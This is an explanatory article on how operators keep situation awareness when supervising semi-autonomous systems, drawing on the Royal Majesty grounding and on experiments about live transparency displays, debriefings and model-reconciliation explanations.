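# How explanation and review shape operators' situation awareness of autonomous systems

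## Situation awareness, mental models and the supervision of autonomous systems

A semi-autonomous system acts by itself for stretches of time while a person, the operator, supervises it and may have to step in. Examples include drones on a planned route, cars that hold their lane and distance, ships on a track-keeping autopilot and airliners under a flight management computer. The operator may hardly touch the controls for most of a mission but must know what is going on well enough to notice trouble and act in time.

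Human-factors researchers call that knowledge situation awareness. It depends on the operator's beliefs about the system, its abilities and its weaknesses, which change more slowly. When those beliefs are wrong, a competent operator can watch a machine go wrong for hours without noticing. An explanation of the machine's behaviour could correct them, but an operator in the middle of a mission often has no attention to spare for one. This is why researchers are interested in explaining and reviewing the behaviour afterwards, when there is time, so that the operator starts the next mission with a better understanding.

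### Awareness of the moment, knowledge of the system

The usual definition of situation awareness was published in 1988 by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2022) starts from this definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the environment within some span of time and space, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. A drone operator who reads a battery level of 40 percent and a strong headwind has level 1. Realising that the drone is using more power than planned is level 2, and seeing that it will not make it home is level 3.

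The levels usually build on one another, but they can fail separately. An operator may read every number correctly and still misunderstand the situation. The remedy therefore depends on which level failed. A brighter display helps an operator who didn't see a warning, but does little for one who saw it and misinterpreted it.

Awareness in this sense is associated with performance. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, across military operations, aviation and other fields, in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed. That count shows that the link appears in many settings but gives little information about its size.

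A mental model, by contrast, consists of a person's lasting beliefs about how a system works, what it can do and where it fails. A driver may know that her car's lane-keeping system can lose track of the lane when the markings are worn. That belief is part of her mental model, whether or not she is driving. Noticing that the markings are worn on the road she is driving on now is situation awareness. A driver can have either without the other. An expert looking out of the side window may know about this limitation but miss the worn markings ahead, while a newcomer watching the road closely may see them without knowing that they matter.

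The boundary between mental models and situation awareness shifts with the technology. The National Academies point out that the division of work between people and machines used to be fairly fixed, so an operator could learn it once and keep it as part of a stable mental model. When people and machines hand tasks back and forth during a mission, the operator has to update that knowledge from minute to minute.

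### The task, the machine and who is doing what

Supervising a machine gives a person more to keep track of than doing the work by hand. The operator must still know where the ship is, how deep the water is and what the traffic is doing, but must also follow the machine. According to Endsley's conference presentation *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019), an operator needs to know what information the system has and lacks about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will or can do next, and whether it can handle the conditions coming up or needs a person to intervene.

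Operators also need to know how the work is divided, including who is steering, who is checking the position, and who will handle the next turn. The National Academies committee treats current assignments as part of awareness of the task environment, which it lists alongside awareness of one's teammate and awareness of oneself (a tired or poorly trained operator should know it and pass work on). The division of work deserves its own category, though, because operators can be wrong about it even when the equipment is working as designed. For example, an officer may assume that a working alarm is checking the ship's position when neither the alarm nor anyone else is doing so.

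### How a mental model produces awareness

Operators do not take in everything, and their beliefs about the system affect what they take in and how they understand it. This happens in several steps, most of which Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe for teams in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*: mental models shape which cues people notice, how they interpret them, and what they expect to happen next.

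An operator's mental model of a system affects first what she pays attention to and then how she interprets it. A driver who believes that her car steers by the lane paint glances at the paint, while one who thinks it steers by a stored map has no reason to. If the steering wheel twitches, the first driver takes it as a sign that the system is losing track of the paint, while the second may attribute it to a gust of wind.

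People also use their mental models to fill gaps. Much of what matters is out of sight, such as the internal state of the software or the road beyond the bend, and people assume that the unseen part is as it normally is. They combine these assumptions with the cues to predict, for example, whether the car will hold its lane through road works. Because nobody can perceive the future, projection, Endsley's third level of situation awareness, depends almost entirely on this step.

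Finally, the operator compares the prediction with what happened. If the two differ, the operator is surprised and has a chance to revise their mental model. Lou and colleagues describe this comparing and adjusting as the process that keeps a team's understanding aligned over time.

Operators also use their mental model to decide what counts as a surprise, so they can attribute a cue that contradicts it to a faulty sensor or an inattentive colleague and leave the model unchanged. Earlier research reviewed in *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) found that practitioners often hold "buggy" mental models of their automation and are largely unaware of it. Learning from surprise alone is therefore slow, and operators may not learn about a rare failure until it happens.

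It also assumes that the system stays the same long enough for a person to learn it. Lou and colleagues argue that this assumption is harder to maintain for agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out long sequences of actions on their own), because an agent's goals, tools and constraints may change from one use to the next. Their argument is conceptual and not supported by an experiment, but the concern applies to any machine that receives software updates.

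### Out of the loop

Automation makes situation awareness harder to maintain by changing what the operator does. Someone who steers by hand must keep collecting information to steer, while someone who supervises an autopilot can let that information go unnoticed. This leads to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which the operator is slow to notice that the automation has failed and poorly prepared to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) applied the phrase to ships' officers, who once actively gathered the information they used to control the vessel and now passively monitor equipment. The manual for that ship's autopilot had warned that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in overseeing it.

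Endsley and Kiris tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made route decisions in a simulated car-navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The program's authority ranged from none, to giving advice, to acting only with consent, to deciding everything. It then failed, and participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with automation took longer to reach a decision after the failure, and their slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The loss was mainly at level 2, as people could still report the facts in front of them but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from active to passive processing of information. The loss was smaller when people stayed involved in the decisions. The study used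 a single laboratory task, far removed from work on a ship's bridge, but it distinguished between perceiving facts and understanding them, which is rarely possible with accident reports.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in their meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked the automation in each by degree, counting a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The declines in awareness and post-failure performance seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action.

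So the better the system normally performs, the less the operator tends to know about the current situation when something goes wrong. The operator then has only their mental model to work with, and relies on it heavily when they have to catch up quickly.

### Mode confusion

Operators can fall out of the loop by losing track of the machine's mode. A mode is a setting that changes what the system does with the same inputs, as when an autopilot holds either a compass course or a line on a chart. Lützhöft and Dekker summarise 1995 work by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots and cockpit automation, as describing mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. Modes on older equipment changed only when someone changed them, but newer equipment can also switch modes by itself in response to its surroundings or internal state, and the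 operator has to notice when it does.

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts, or refrains from acting, on the belief that a machine is in one mode when it is in another. The NTSB gives the example of an Air Inter Airbus A320 that hit a mountainside on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992. According to the French investigation, the pilots meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. But the control unit was in its other descent mode, and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The displays for the two modes looked almost the same.

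Sarter and Woods also described how such errors grow. A small trigger opens a gap between where people think they are and where the machine has taken them, and the gap widens unnoticed. Lützhöft and Dekker summarise the conditions that favour this, all of which were present on one ship: automation that acts without a new instruction, users' incomplete mental models, and weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do.

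### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. The next night, in clear weather, it ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, ten miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB found that all the navigation equipment worked except for one cable connection.

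The ship's GPS receiver sent its position to an autopilot, which steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna worked loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do, and estimated the position from the ship's compass heading and speed log. This estimate left out anything pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and displayed two small codes on its screen, "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for no valid satellite solution. It stood in the chart room, behind the main console. It had an output for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected it.

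The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to mark such data as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read the mark, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to send blank fields or a frozen position. So the map on the main console looked normal and showed the ship on course.

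An alarm for bad positions compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if they were more than 200 metres apart. It could not go off now because both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed.

The officers' beliefs about GPS failures came from earlier voyages, when the signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes. The ship's superstructure or buildings in port had probably blocked the antenna's view. During these dropouts, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. The crew called this "chopping" and had a routine for it. It became much rarer after the cruise line moved the antenna in February 1995. From this experience, an officer could reasonably conclude that a GPS fault would be obvious, and that a steady map with no alarm meant the position was good. That rule fitted the failures they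 had met, but not a receiver that had permanently lost its satellite signal and was feeding the autopilot smooth, plausible estimates.

The officers interpreted what followed according to that rule. They plotted a fix on the paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS. The chart therefore matched the console without independently checking the position. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the two codes during their watches, although they knew what the codes meant. The officers were looking at the screen for a position, and Lützhöft and Dekker point out that the codes were about a sixth of the size of the position digits.

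A Loran-C receiver near the GPS, which used signals from radio stations on land, could have exposed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the ship's actual position. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and as far as he knew, the GPS was still working.

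At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo seven miles off the port bow. He was expecting the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, there at about that time, and the echo coincided with the buoy's mark on the radar map. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself. The echo was probably from the AR buoy, which marks a wreck about 15 miles from BA. He told the master that the ship had passed BA, and the master did not ask whether he had seen it with his own eyes. The false belief about the ship's position now appeared to have independent confirmation.

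The second officer took over at 20:00, and no one told him about the unconfirmed buoy. He cut the radar range from 12 miles to 6, a normal step when nearing land. At around 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which are not generally visible from the traffic lanes about 30 miles away. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing further. At 20:42 a fishing vessel radioed a "cruise boat" to warn that it was in an unusual place. Nobody has established whether he heard the call. If he did, he had little reason to think it concerned his ship, because the position given was far from where he thought he was.

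The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, but twice told the master that he had. He testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Some time after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship sailed through it. At 22:20 the ship swerved to port and then sharply to starboard. The second officer, still sure that the ship was in the traffic lane, suspected the steering. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar, set to a 12-mile range, saw Nantucket less than ten miles away and ordered hard right rudder. The ship ran aground at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. The master had the two receivers checked only after the grounding, and learned that the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles.

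Endsley's levels help to sort these failures. Missing the codes on the receiver was a failure of perception. Misreading the other cues was a failure of comprehension. The lookouts reported the lights and the discoloured water, and the second officer noticed that the buoy was missing, but he interpreted each cue as consistent with the ship being safely in its lane. He therefore projected a quiet run to Boston.

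The NTSB named several causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them in it, the poor design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. Lützhöft and Dekker object that such findings still rely on the idea that people should have tried harder. In their view, the officers overlooked no warnings, because nothing that happened was a warning to someone who understood the situation as they did. This is a persuasive explanation of how the officers interpreted the lights and the water, but it is less persuasive about the BB buoy. They suggest that the second officer may have seen reporting the buoy as equivalent to reporting a position. But he told the master he had seen the buoy when he had not, against standing orders, and that took away the master's chance to find the error.

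The two accounts also differ on what the officers knew. Lützhöft and Dekker write that the whole bridge crew understood the dead-reckoning mode, while the NTSB found a lack of knowledge about it. Judging by the testimony, the officers knew what the codes stood for but probably did not know that this mode disabled the alarm they relied on. None of them had formal training on the system, and the second officer had learned the bridge from colleagues during three weeks of routine sailing. Their mental model lacked this fact about the alarm, and uneventful sailing would not have taught it to them.

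### Reliance, transparency and explanation

The officers were right to trust the GPS on most days, since it had served the ship well for three years. Calibrated reliance means relying on a system where it is reliable and stepping in where it is not, which is more exact than having the right amount of trust overall. To do that, an operator has to know roughly where the system's error boundary lies, the boundary between the conditions in which it succeeds and those in which it fails. The crew of the Royal Majesty took chopping to be the condition in which the GPS failed. Operators can also rely too little on a system, and switch off or ignore one that would have done the job.

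Two kinds of information could help. Display transparency is live information about what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Large letters reading "dead reckoning" on the main console would have provided this. An explanation gives the reasons for a system's decision, usually afterwards. For example, after an episode of chopping, someone might have told the crew what had set off the alarm and in what circumstances it would stay silent.

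The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) says that transparency directly improves situation awareness. In fast, time-pressed operations, the committee expects explanations mainly to improve mental models, which can improve awareness later. For live displays, it cites a review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies, which found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop failures. Its view of explanations rests on the committee's judgement, and researchers still dispute how much information operators should receive during the mission and how much before or after it.

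The judgement is plausible, given how much of awareness comes from the mental model, but it holds only if the explanation corrects the belief that is actually wrong and the operator accepts it. The operator must also remember the correction until the next mission, which may be months away and very different from the last. When the red lights appear, the operator must recall the correction and interpret them differently because of it. In the Royal Majesty case, the NTSB recommended training, but also alarms that sound until someone silences them and automatic comparison of position receivers. The alarms and the comparison would work regardless of what the officers remembered. The case for explaining and reviewing afterwards therefore depends on whether what an operator learns after one mission can improve awareness in the next, which can be tested.

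## When to explain: during the mission, before it or after it

An operator can learn why a system behaves as it does from a briefing before the mission, a display during it, or a review afterwards. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) predicts that explanations in fast operations will help mainly on later missions, and it relies on live displays to support decisions in the moment. It predicts that explanations will affect the current decision as well only when operators have time to read and think.

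The committee reasoned that people under heavy workload cannot take in a long explanation. This is plausible, but the committee offered it as opinion and listed the best timing as an open research question. Most transparency experiments have tested information that people receive while the system is acting, so the evidence is strongest for live displays.

### What a live display can show

Many of these experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model sorts the information a system can give its operator into three levels, which follow Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

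Level 1 covers what the system is doing and intends to do, including its goal, its progress and the actions it proposes. A map might show a drone's proposed route as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator approves it.

Level 2 covers the system's reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as fuel, terrain and no-fly zones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a map on which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle could arrive and fainter the less suitable its equipment is. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the nearest drone can see at a glance, from its faint icon, that its equipment is less suitable.

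Level 3 covers the system's predictions, including a plan's likely consequences, its chance of success and how uncertain those predictions are. A display might shade a map by risk, or use green, yellow and red to show how reliable the information behind a recommendation is.

Unlike Endsley's levels, which describe what a person knows, the transparency levels describe what the system provides, so an operator can have all three on the screen and still not understand the situation. The transparency levels also don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that for an urgent decision, an operator may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3). The display can then leave out the reasons (level 2), which are also the easiest part for a review to supply later.

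The model's purpose is calibrated reliance. Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to increase trust in every case, since a display that reveals a weakness should make operators trust the system less. They expected workload to rise with the amount of information, because operators have to read it.

### What operators gain from live information

Operators can err by accepting a system's bad advice or by rejecting its good advice. Researchers therefore count correct use (accepting good advice) separately from correct rejection (overriding bad advice). An operator who accepts all advice gets a perfect score for correct use and zero for correct rejection.

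Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people manage several uncrewed vehicles with advice from an agent. According to the National Academies, adding the agent's reasons to the level 1 information increased correct use of the advice by 11 percent and correct rejection of it by 12 percent. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct rejection by another 14 percent, but correct use by only 2 percent, so it mainly helped people catch bad advice.

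A later experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), used a similar task. Its 131 participants, all students, each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds to decide on each mission, with a recommendation that was right three times out of four. For half of the missions, the display also showed how the recommender worked out its advice, including which environmental factors it counted and how they would affect each vehicle. With this information, participants judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. Workload had been expected to rise, but it may have fallen because the display did some calculations that participants would otherwise have had to do in their heads.

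Some participants also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. This brought no overall benefit. When the label read "somewhat", they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. That seems at odds with Mercado's result, but Mercado's participants learned what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. An operator who sees only a one-word confidence rating has a reason to be careful but doesn't know what to check.

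Reviews of this research, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues, generally find that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the system. In two of them, the improvement came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice. In a third, people with more information caught fewer of the system's errors. Some participants probably saw that the system had given reasons and did not check them. This is a serious problem for supervision, which matters most when the system is wrong.

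The students also had nothing else to do while they compared the two vehicles. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on transparency in a much more realistic setting, with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the displays showed what automation was doing at the level of single components, such as controllers and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold), and this appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures by itself and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

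The automation in the third experiment is closer to a semi-autonomous system than a single controller is, so that experiment's result is more relevant here. The result is a reason not to assume that what works for a valve controller will work for a machine that pursues a plan. It does not show that transparency is useless for such machines, because the experiment changed both the form of the display and the kind of automation.

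Recent experiments suggest that a little well-chosen information gives most of the benefit. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. When the robot indicated its guess, on a screen or by voice, people and robot agreed on the target more often and people had to correct it less. Also giving the robot's confidence in every possible target did not consistently improve the results. In a simple shelving task, 52 percent of participants preferred the full on-screen version and 24 percent preferred the version with only the top guess. In a more cluttered sorting task, 16 percent preferred the full version and 48 percent the simple one. The sample is small, but these preferences fit the idea that people want less detail when the task gets harder.

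The way information reaches the operator also matters. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people watch for vehicles or drones converging on an autonomous vehicle. Compared with screens alone, a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard came from improved their awareness without adding to their workload. Participants rated their own awareness, so the scores reflect confidence as well as knowledge. The vest also conveyed only where the hazards were. A vibration can do that quickly, but it is hard to see how it could convey why a drone chose one route over another.

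### What live information costs

Reading an explanation takes an operator's attention away from other things. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit and the drawback of explanations separately, in two experiments with the video game Minecraft. In both, a person and a software robot worked towards building a house. The robot could gather and craft materials but could not build.

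In the first experiment, 48 people watched three recorded or simulated episodes of play, about ten minutes each.

The display showed either no explanation, a short phrase stating the robot's current status, or a decision tree. The tree was a small diagram of the conditions the robot checks and the action that follows from each, with the current path highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted the game and asked multiple-choice questions about it. The explanations did not affect level 1 awareness, since people could already see what was going on. Both the phrase and the tree improved level 2, but only the tree improved level 3, the ability to predict what the robot would do.

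In the second experiment, 30 participants had to build the house themselves, working with the robot. They built it three times, once with each kind of display, and the researchers timed each build. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their speeds when building alone fell into two clusters, which the researchers labelled experts (17 people) and novices (13). Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with either the decision tree or no explanation. The decision tree gave them no advantage over no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display showed both the robot's choice of action and its prediction of their own actions than when it showed only the robot's choice.

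The display that gave spectators the most awareness did not help people who were building a house. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the experts could already predict this cooperative robot well enough, so reading about it took their attention and taught them little. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure awareness in the second experiment, where stopping the game to ask questions would have disrupted the building. The groups were also small, and the researchers used the participants' own data to divide them. Although the decision tree made nobody faster, participants as a whole rated the robot that had it as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, so a designer who asked only which version they liked would have chosen it.

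Extra information can also do harm when the operator has plenty of time to read it. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people supervise a convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles in a simulated city while watching for hostile targets and reading messages from a commander. An agent suggested a change of route six times in each of three missions, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the underlying information was.

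| What the agent showed | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Correct route decisions (of 18) | Trust in the agent (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 14.10 | 58.55 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 15.70 | 54.40 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.70 | 61.60 |

When the agent gave the reason for its suggestions, people accepted about two thirds fewer wrong ones. Adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. The differences in correct route decisions overall were smaller and less certain. The group that caught the most errors also trusted the agent least, although only its difference in trust ratings from the third group was statistically reliable.

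Lack of time does not explain the third group's errors, because the simulation paused when participants acknowledged a suggestion and resumed only after they accepted or rejected it. Overall workload did not differ between the groups, and the third group reported less time pressure and frustration than the second. Wright and colleagues think the added information was ambiguous. Someone who learns that a report is six hours old still has to decide whether it is too old to act on, and may find it easier to leave that decision to the agent. If so, operators may not notice when a display gives them too much information, and asking them about their workload will not reveal it.

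In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but the age of the information still seemed to encourage acceptance. An operator who can see both routes can judge a suggestion directly and needs the agent's reasons less.

### A formula for the trade-off

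Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, put the balance between understanding and workload into mathematical form. They used the information bottleneck, a method for simplifying a description while keeping whatever helps to predict some quantity of interest. Let X be the features that a system considers, Y the value it assigns to them, and Z a simplified explanation that groups the features together. The best explanation is the Z that maximises

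I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits the explanation retains about the system's values. The second, complexity, is the number of bits it carries about the features. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The number β sets how heavily complexity counts against an explanation.

In an invented example, a ground robot crosses eight equally common kinds of terrain. It assigns no penalty to four of them, a small penalty to two and a large penalty to the other two. An explanation that lists all eight has a complexity of 3 bits, but only 1.5 of those bits concern the penalties. Sorting the terrain into three groups by penalty keeps the same 1.5 bits and halves the complexity. Sorting it into "penalty" and "no penalty" reduces both the complexity and the information about penalties to 1 bit. If β is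 0.5, the three groups score highest at 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the two groups and 0 for the full list.

If β is greater than 1, every one of these explanations has a negative score, so the best choice is to give none. This is true in general, because a summary of the features cannot contain more bits about the values than about the features themselves.

Sanneman and colleagues tested the link to human behaviour in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both, people reported more workload when explanations were more complex, and understood the system's features less well when the explanation was a poorer guide to the system's values. But explanations with the same number of bits can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. In the colour task, where the explanations were harder to draw clearly, how well an explanation conveyed the system's values did not track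 how well people understood what the system would do.

The formula has no term for time, but β could represent how busy the operator is. It would then be high while alarms are sounding and low in a debriefing an hour later. An explanation that is not worth giving during the alarms may be worth giving in full at the debriefing.

### Displaced transparency

The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller makes that argument without the mathematics. People introduce automation largely so that an operator can do more with the same attention. Following a display that explains everything the automation does uses up some of that attention, and uses the most when the operator is busiest. Sometimes live information is unavailable because an enemy is jamming the radio or a spacecraft is too far away.

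Miller proposes displaced transparency, which means giving the operator the same kind of information at another time. Before the mission, planning and training can cover the system's goals and how it will choose between alternatives. Afterwards, explanations and debriefings can cover how it assessed the situation and why it acted as it did. Managers already do this with human subordinates when they agree on the aims in advance, let people do the work, and discuss it afterwards.

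He illustrates this with a reconnaissance mission. Suppose a supervisor and a drone share a plan. The drone will spend the first hour flying to the search area and the second hour searching. At minute 120, if it has found a target, it will stay and monitor the target for an hour. If not, it will fly on to an exit point.

At minute 45, the supervisor has received no messages. She still knows from the plan that the drone is on its way to the search area and roughly where it is (level 1), that it is going there to search (level 2), and that the search will begin in 15 minutes (level 3). She can give her attention to something else.

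The plan also makes messages shorter. If the drone reports a target at minute 90, the operator knows what it will do at minute 120. If she misses that report but learns at minute 130 that the drone is monitoring, she can infer that she missed a detection and ask about that instead of asking for a full account of the mission. A fuel leak that ruins the plan is also easier to discuss, because the plan already lays out what will be lost.

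Miller cites research by Entin and Serfaty (1999) as evidence that high-performing teams, particularly in safety-critical work, often communicate less, and less explicitly, than poorly integrated ones. People who have trained and planned together can leave much unsaid when the workload is high. Human teams are only a partial guide to working with machines, however, because colleagues share a profession and its jargon, and can usually tell when the other person is confused. A team can also be quiet because nobody has noticed a problem.

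The weak point of the minute-45 example is that the supervisor's picture is an expectation, and Miller acknowledges that it may be wrong if the drone cannot communicate. Silence means all is well only if the drone would detect a departure from the plan and could report it. The officers of the Royal Majesty also had a planned track, and their autopilot was silent because it had detected nothing. The plan even helped mislead the chief officer about the BA buoy. Planning can reduce the information an operator needs during a mission, but some independent check on the plan is still necessary.

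A debriefing shows the supervisor how the drone behaves where the plan leaves room for judgement. For example, the drone's sensors might pick up a faint, doubtful signal during the search, and the drone might fly on at minute 120 although she expected it to stay. In the debriefing she learns that the drone gives great weight to finishing quickly, and so tends to move on when a detection is doubtful. The explanation comes too late for that target, but if she hears of another faint signal on the next mission and then loses contact, she can predict that the drone will leave, and can send another aircraft to look. The explanation can be short because it has to cover only the difference between her model and the drone's, an idea known as model reconciliation.

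Miller turned the argument into four predictions, which he had not tested when he proposed them:

- When operator and system have matching models, the operator needs less time, effort and communication to reach the same level of awareness.
- Moving transparency information to before or after the mission improves awareness and reduces workload, even when communication is restricted or the operator is busy.
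- Matching the models in advance helps people to infer what a teammate will do in situations that nobody planned for.
- Debriefings and explanations after one mission improve awareness and prediction in later ones, including in unexpected situations.

Miller suggests testing these predictions with a robot that fetches a medical kit from one of several rooms along a corridor. An experimenter could give the person a wrong belief about where the kit is, or about how the robot chooses between kits, correct it at different times, and measure how well the person predicts the robot's behavior. Explanation after the mission depends on the last prediction, for which Miller has only indirect support. Live transparency helps people who work with machines and debriefing helps human teams, and he thinks both probably work by aligning people's models. He may be right, but a debriefing also lets people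 set goals, air grievances and get to know one another, and any of these could improve a team without changing anyone's model of a machine.

### Endsley's case for the live display

In the National Academies' account of the dispute, Endsley and others argue instead that the spread of AI systems that learn will make live displays more important. An operator's mental model of such a system goes out of date, so the operator must rely on what the display currently shows.

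Suppose, for example, that further training after the debriefing makes the reconnaissance drone stay to examine doubtful signals instead of leaving. The supervisor still expects it to leave, and the debriefing has made her more confident of this. A line on her display showing the drone's current plan would correct her expectation, if she had time to read it.

Endsley is concerned with operators who have the attention to read a display but lack up-to-date knowledge, while Miller is concerned with operators who have the knowledge, or could have it, but lack the attention. When a system changes often and its operator is overloaded, both problems arise, and neither a display nor a debriefing is enough by itself.

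The choice is easier when only one of the problems is present. A live display is better for facts that can change during the mission and that the operator can act on, such as the current mode, a lost sensor signal or a new forecast. On the evening of the grounding, the Royal Majesty's officers could not have learned from a review that their receiver had lost its satellites. Information that stays true from one mission to the next, such as how the system weighs speed against thoroughness or where it tends to fail, can wait for a briefing or a debriefing. The case for moving it there is stronger when one person supervises many vehicles, when communication is poor, and when the same operator will work with the system again, since a review does not help an operator who won't.

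The experiments on live displays fit this division fairly well, although none tested it. Brief information about the machine's present aim or status helped the novices in Minecraft and the people steering the robot arm. Fuller accounts, such as the decision tree and the confidence in every target, often failed to help people who were busy. Wright's result is the main exception, since a reason given at the moment of decision prevented many errors. But that reason was brief and concerned a single choice, and the simulation paused while people considered it.

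Missions also have quiet stretches, and a ship's officer on watch in open water may have hours in which to read an explanation. Letting operators ask for explanations when they have time avoids interrupting them at a bad moment, and the National Academies list information on demand among the options that still need research. But it works only if operators ask, and people rarely ask about something they believe they already understand. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, would have had no reason to ask why the map looked normal. A scheduled review can cover the system's decisions whether or not the operator noticed anything odd.

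## What an explanation must contain to correct a mental model

A useful explanation contains the things an operator has wrong and needs to get right, and little else. A full account of why a drone flew as it did could take days, while a debriefing may last half an hour. The operator already knows much of that account, and most of the rest will never matter to her. Choosing what to include requires comparing what she believes about the system with how it works.

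### Model reconciliation

Researchers at Arizona State University developed a way for a program to calculate this comparison. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a program should explain the relevant differences between its own model of the task and the person's. Most earlier programs explained their plans in terms of their own model, which helps an engineer who knows that model but not someone with a different one in mind.

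The method is for planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner's model lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, along with each action's cost, the conditions it requires and the changes it causes. The operator has her own mental version of this model, and any entry in it may be wrong. For example, she may not know that a road is blocked or that the goal has changed.

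Let S be the system's model, O the operator's model of the system, and π the system's plan. C(π, M) is the cost of π if model M is correct, and it is infinite if π would fail. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that works under M. The system's plan is optimal under its own model, so C(π, S) = C*(S). The plan puzzles the operator when C(π, O) > C*(O), which means that she can think of a lower-cost plan or believes that π cannot work.

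An explanation E is a set of corrections to O, each of which brings one entry into line with S. The explanation is complete if

C(π, O + E) = C*(O + E)

An explanation is complete if, once the operator accepts its corrections, the system's plan is also the best plan in her own model. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. It does not correct her other mistakes, much as doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors.

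Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso that moves up and down. The Fetch can topple if it drives with its arm out, so it must first tuck in the arm, which also lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, the robot plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. An operator who doesn't know the robot can topple expects three, without the tuck. If shorter plans are better, the robot's plan is one action longer than the best plan in her model.

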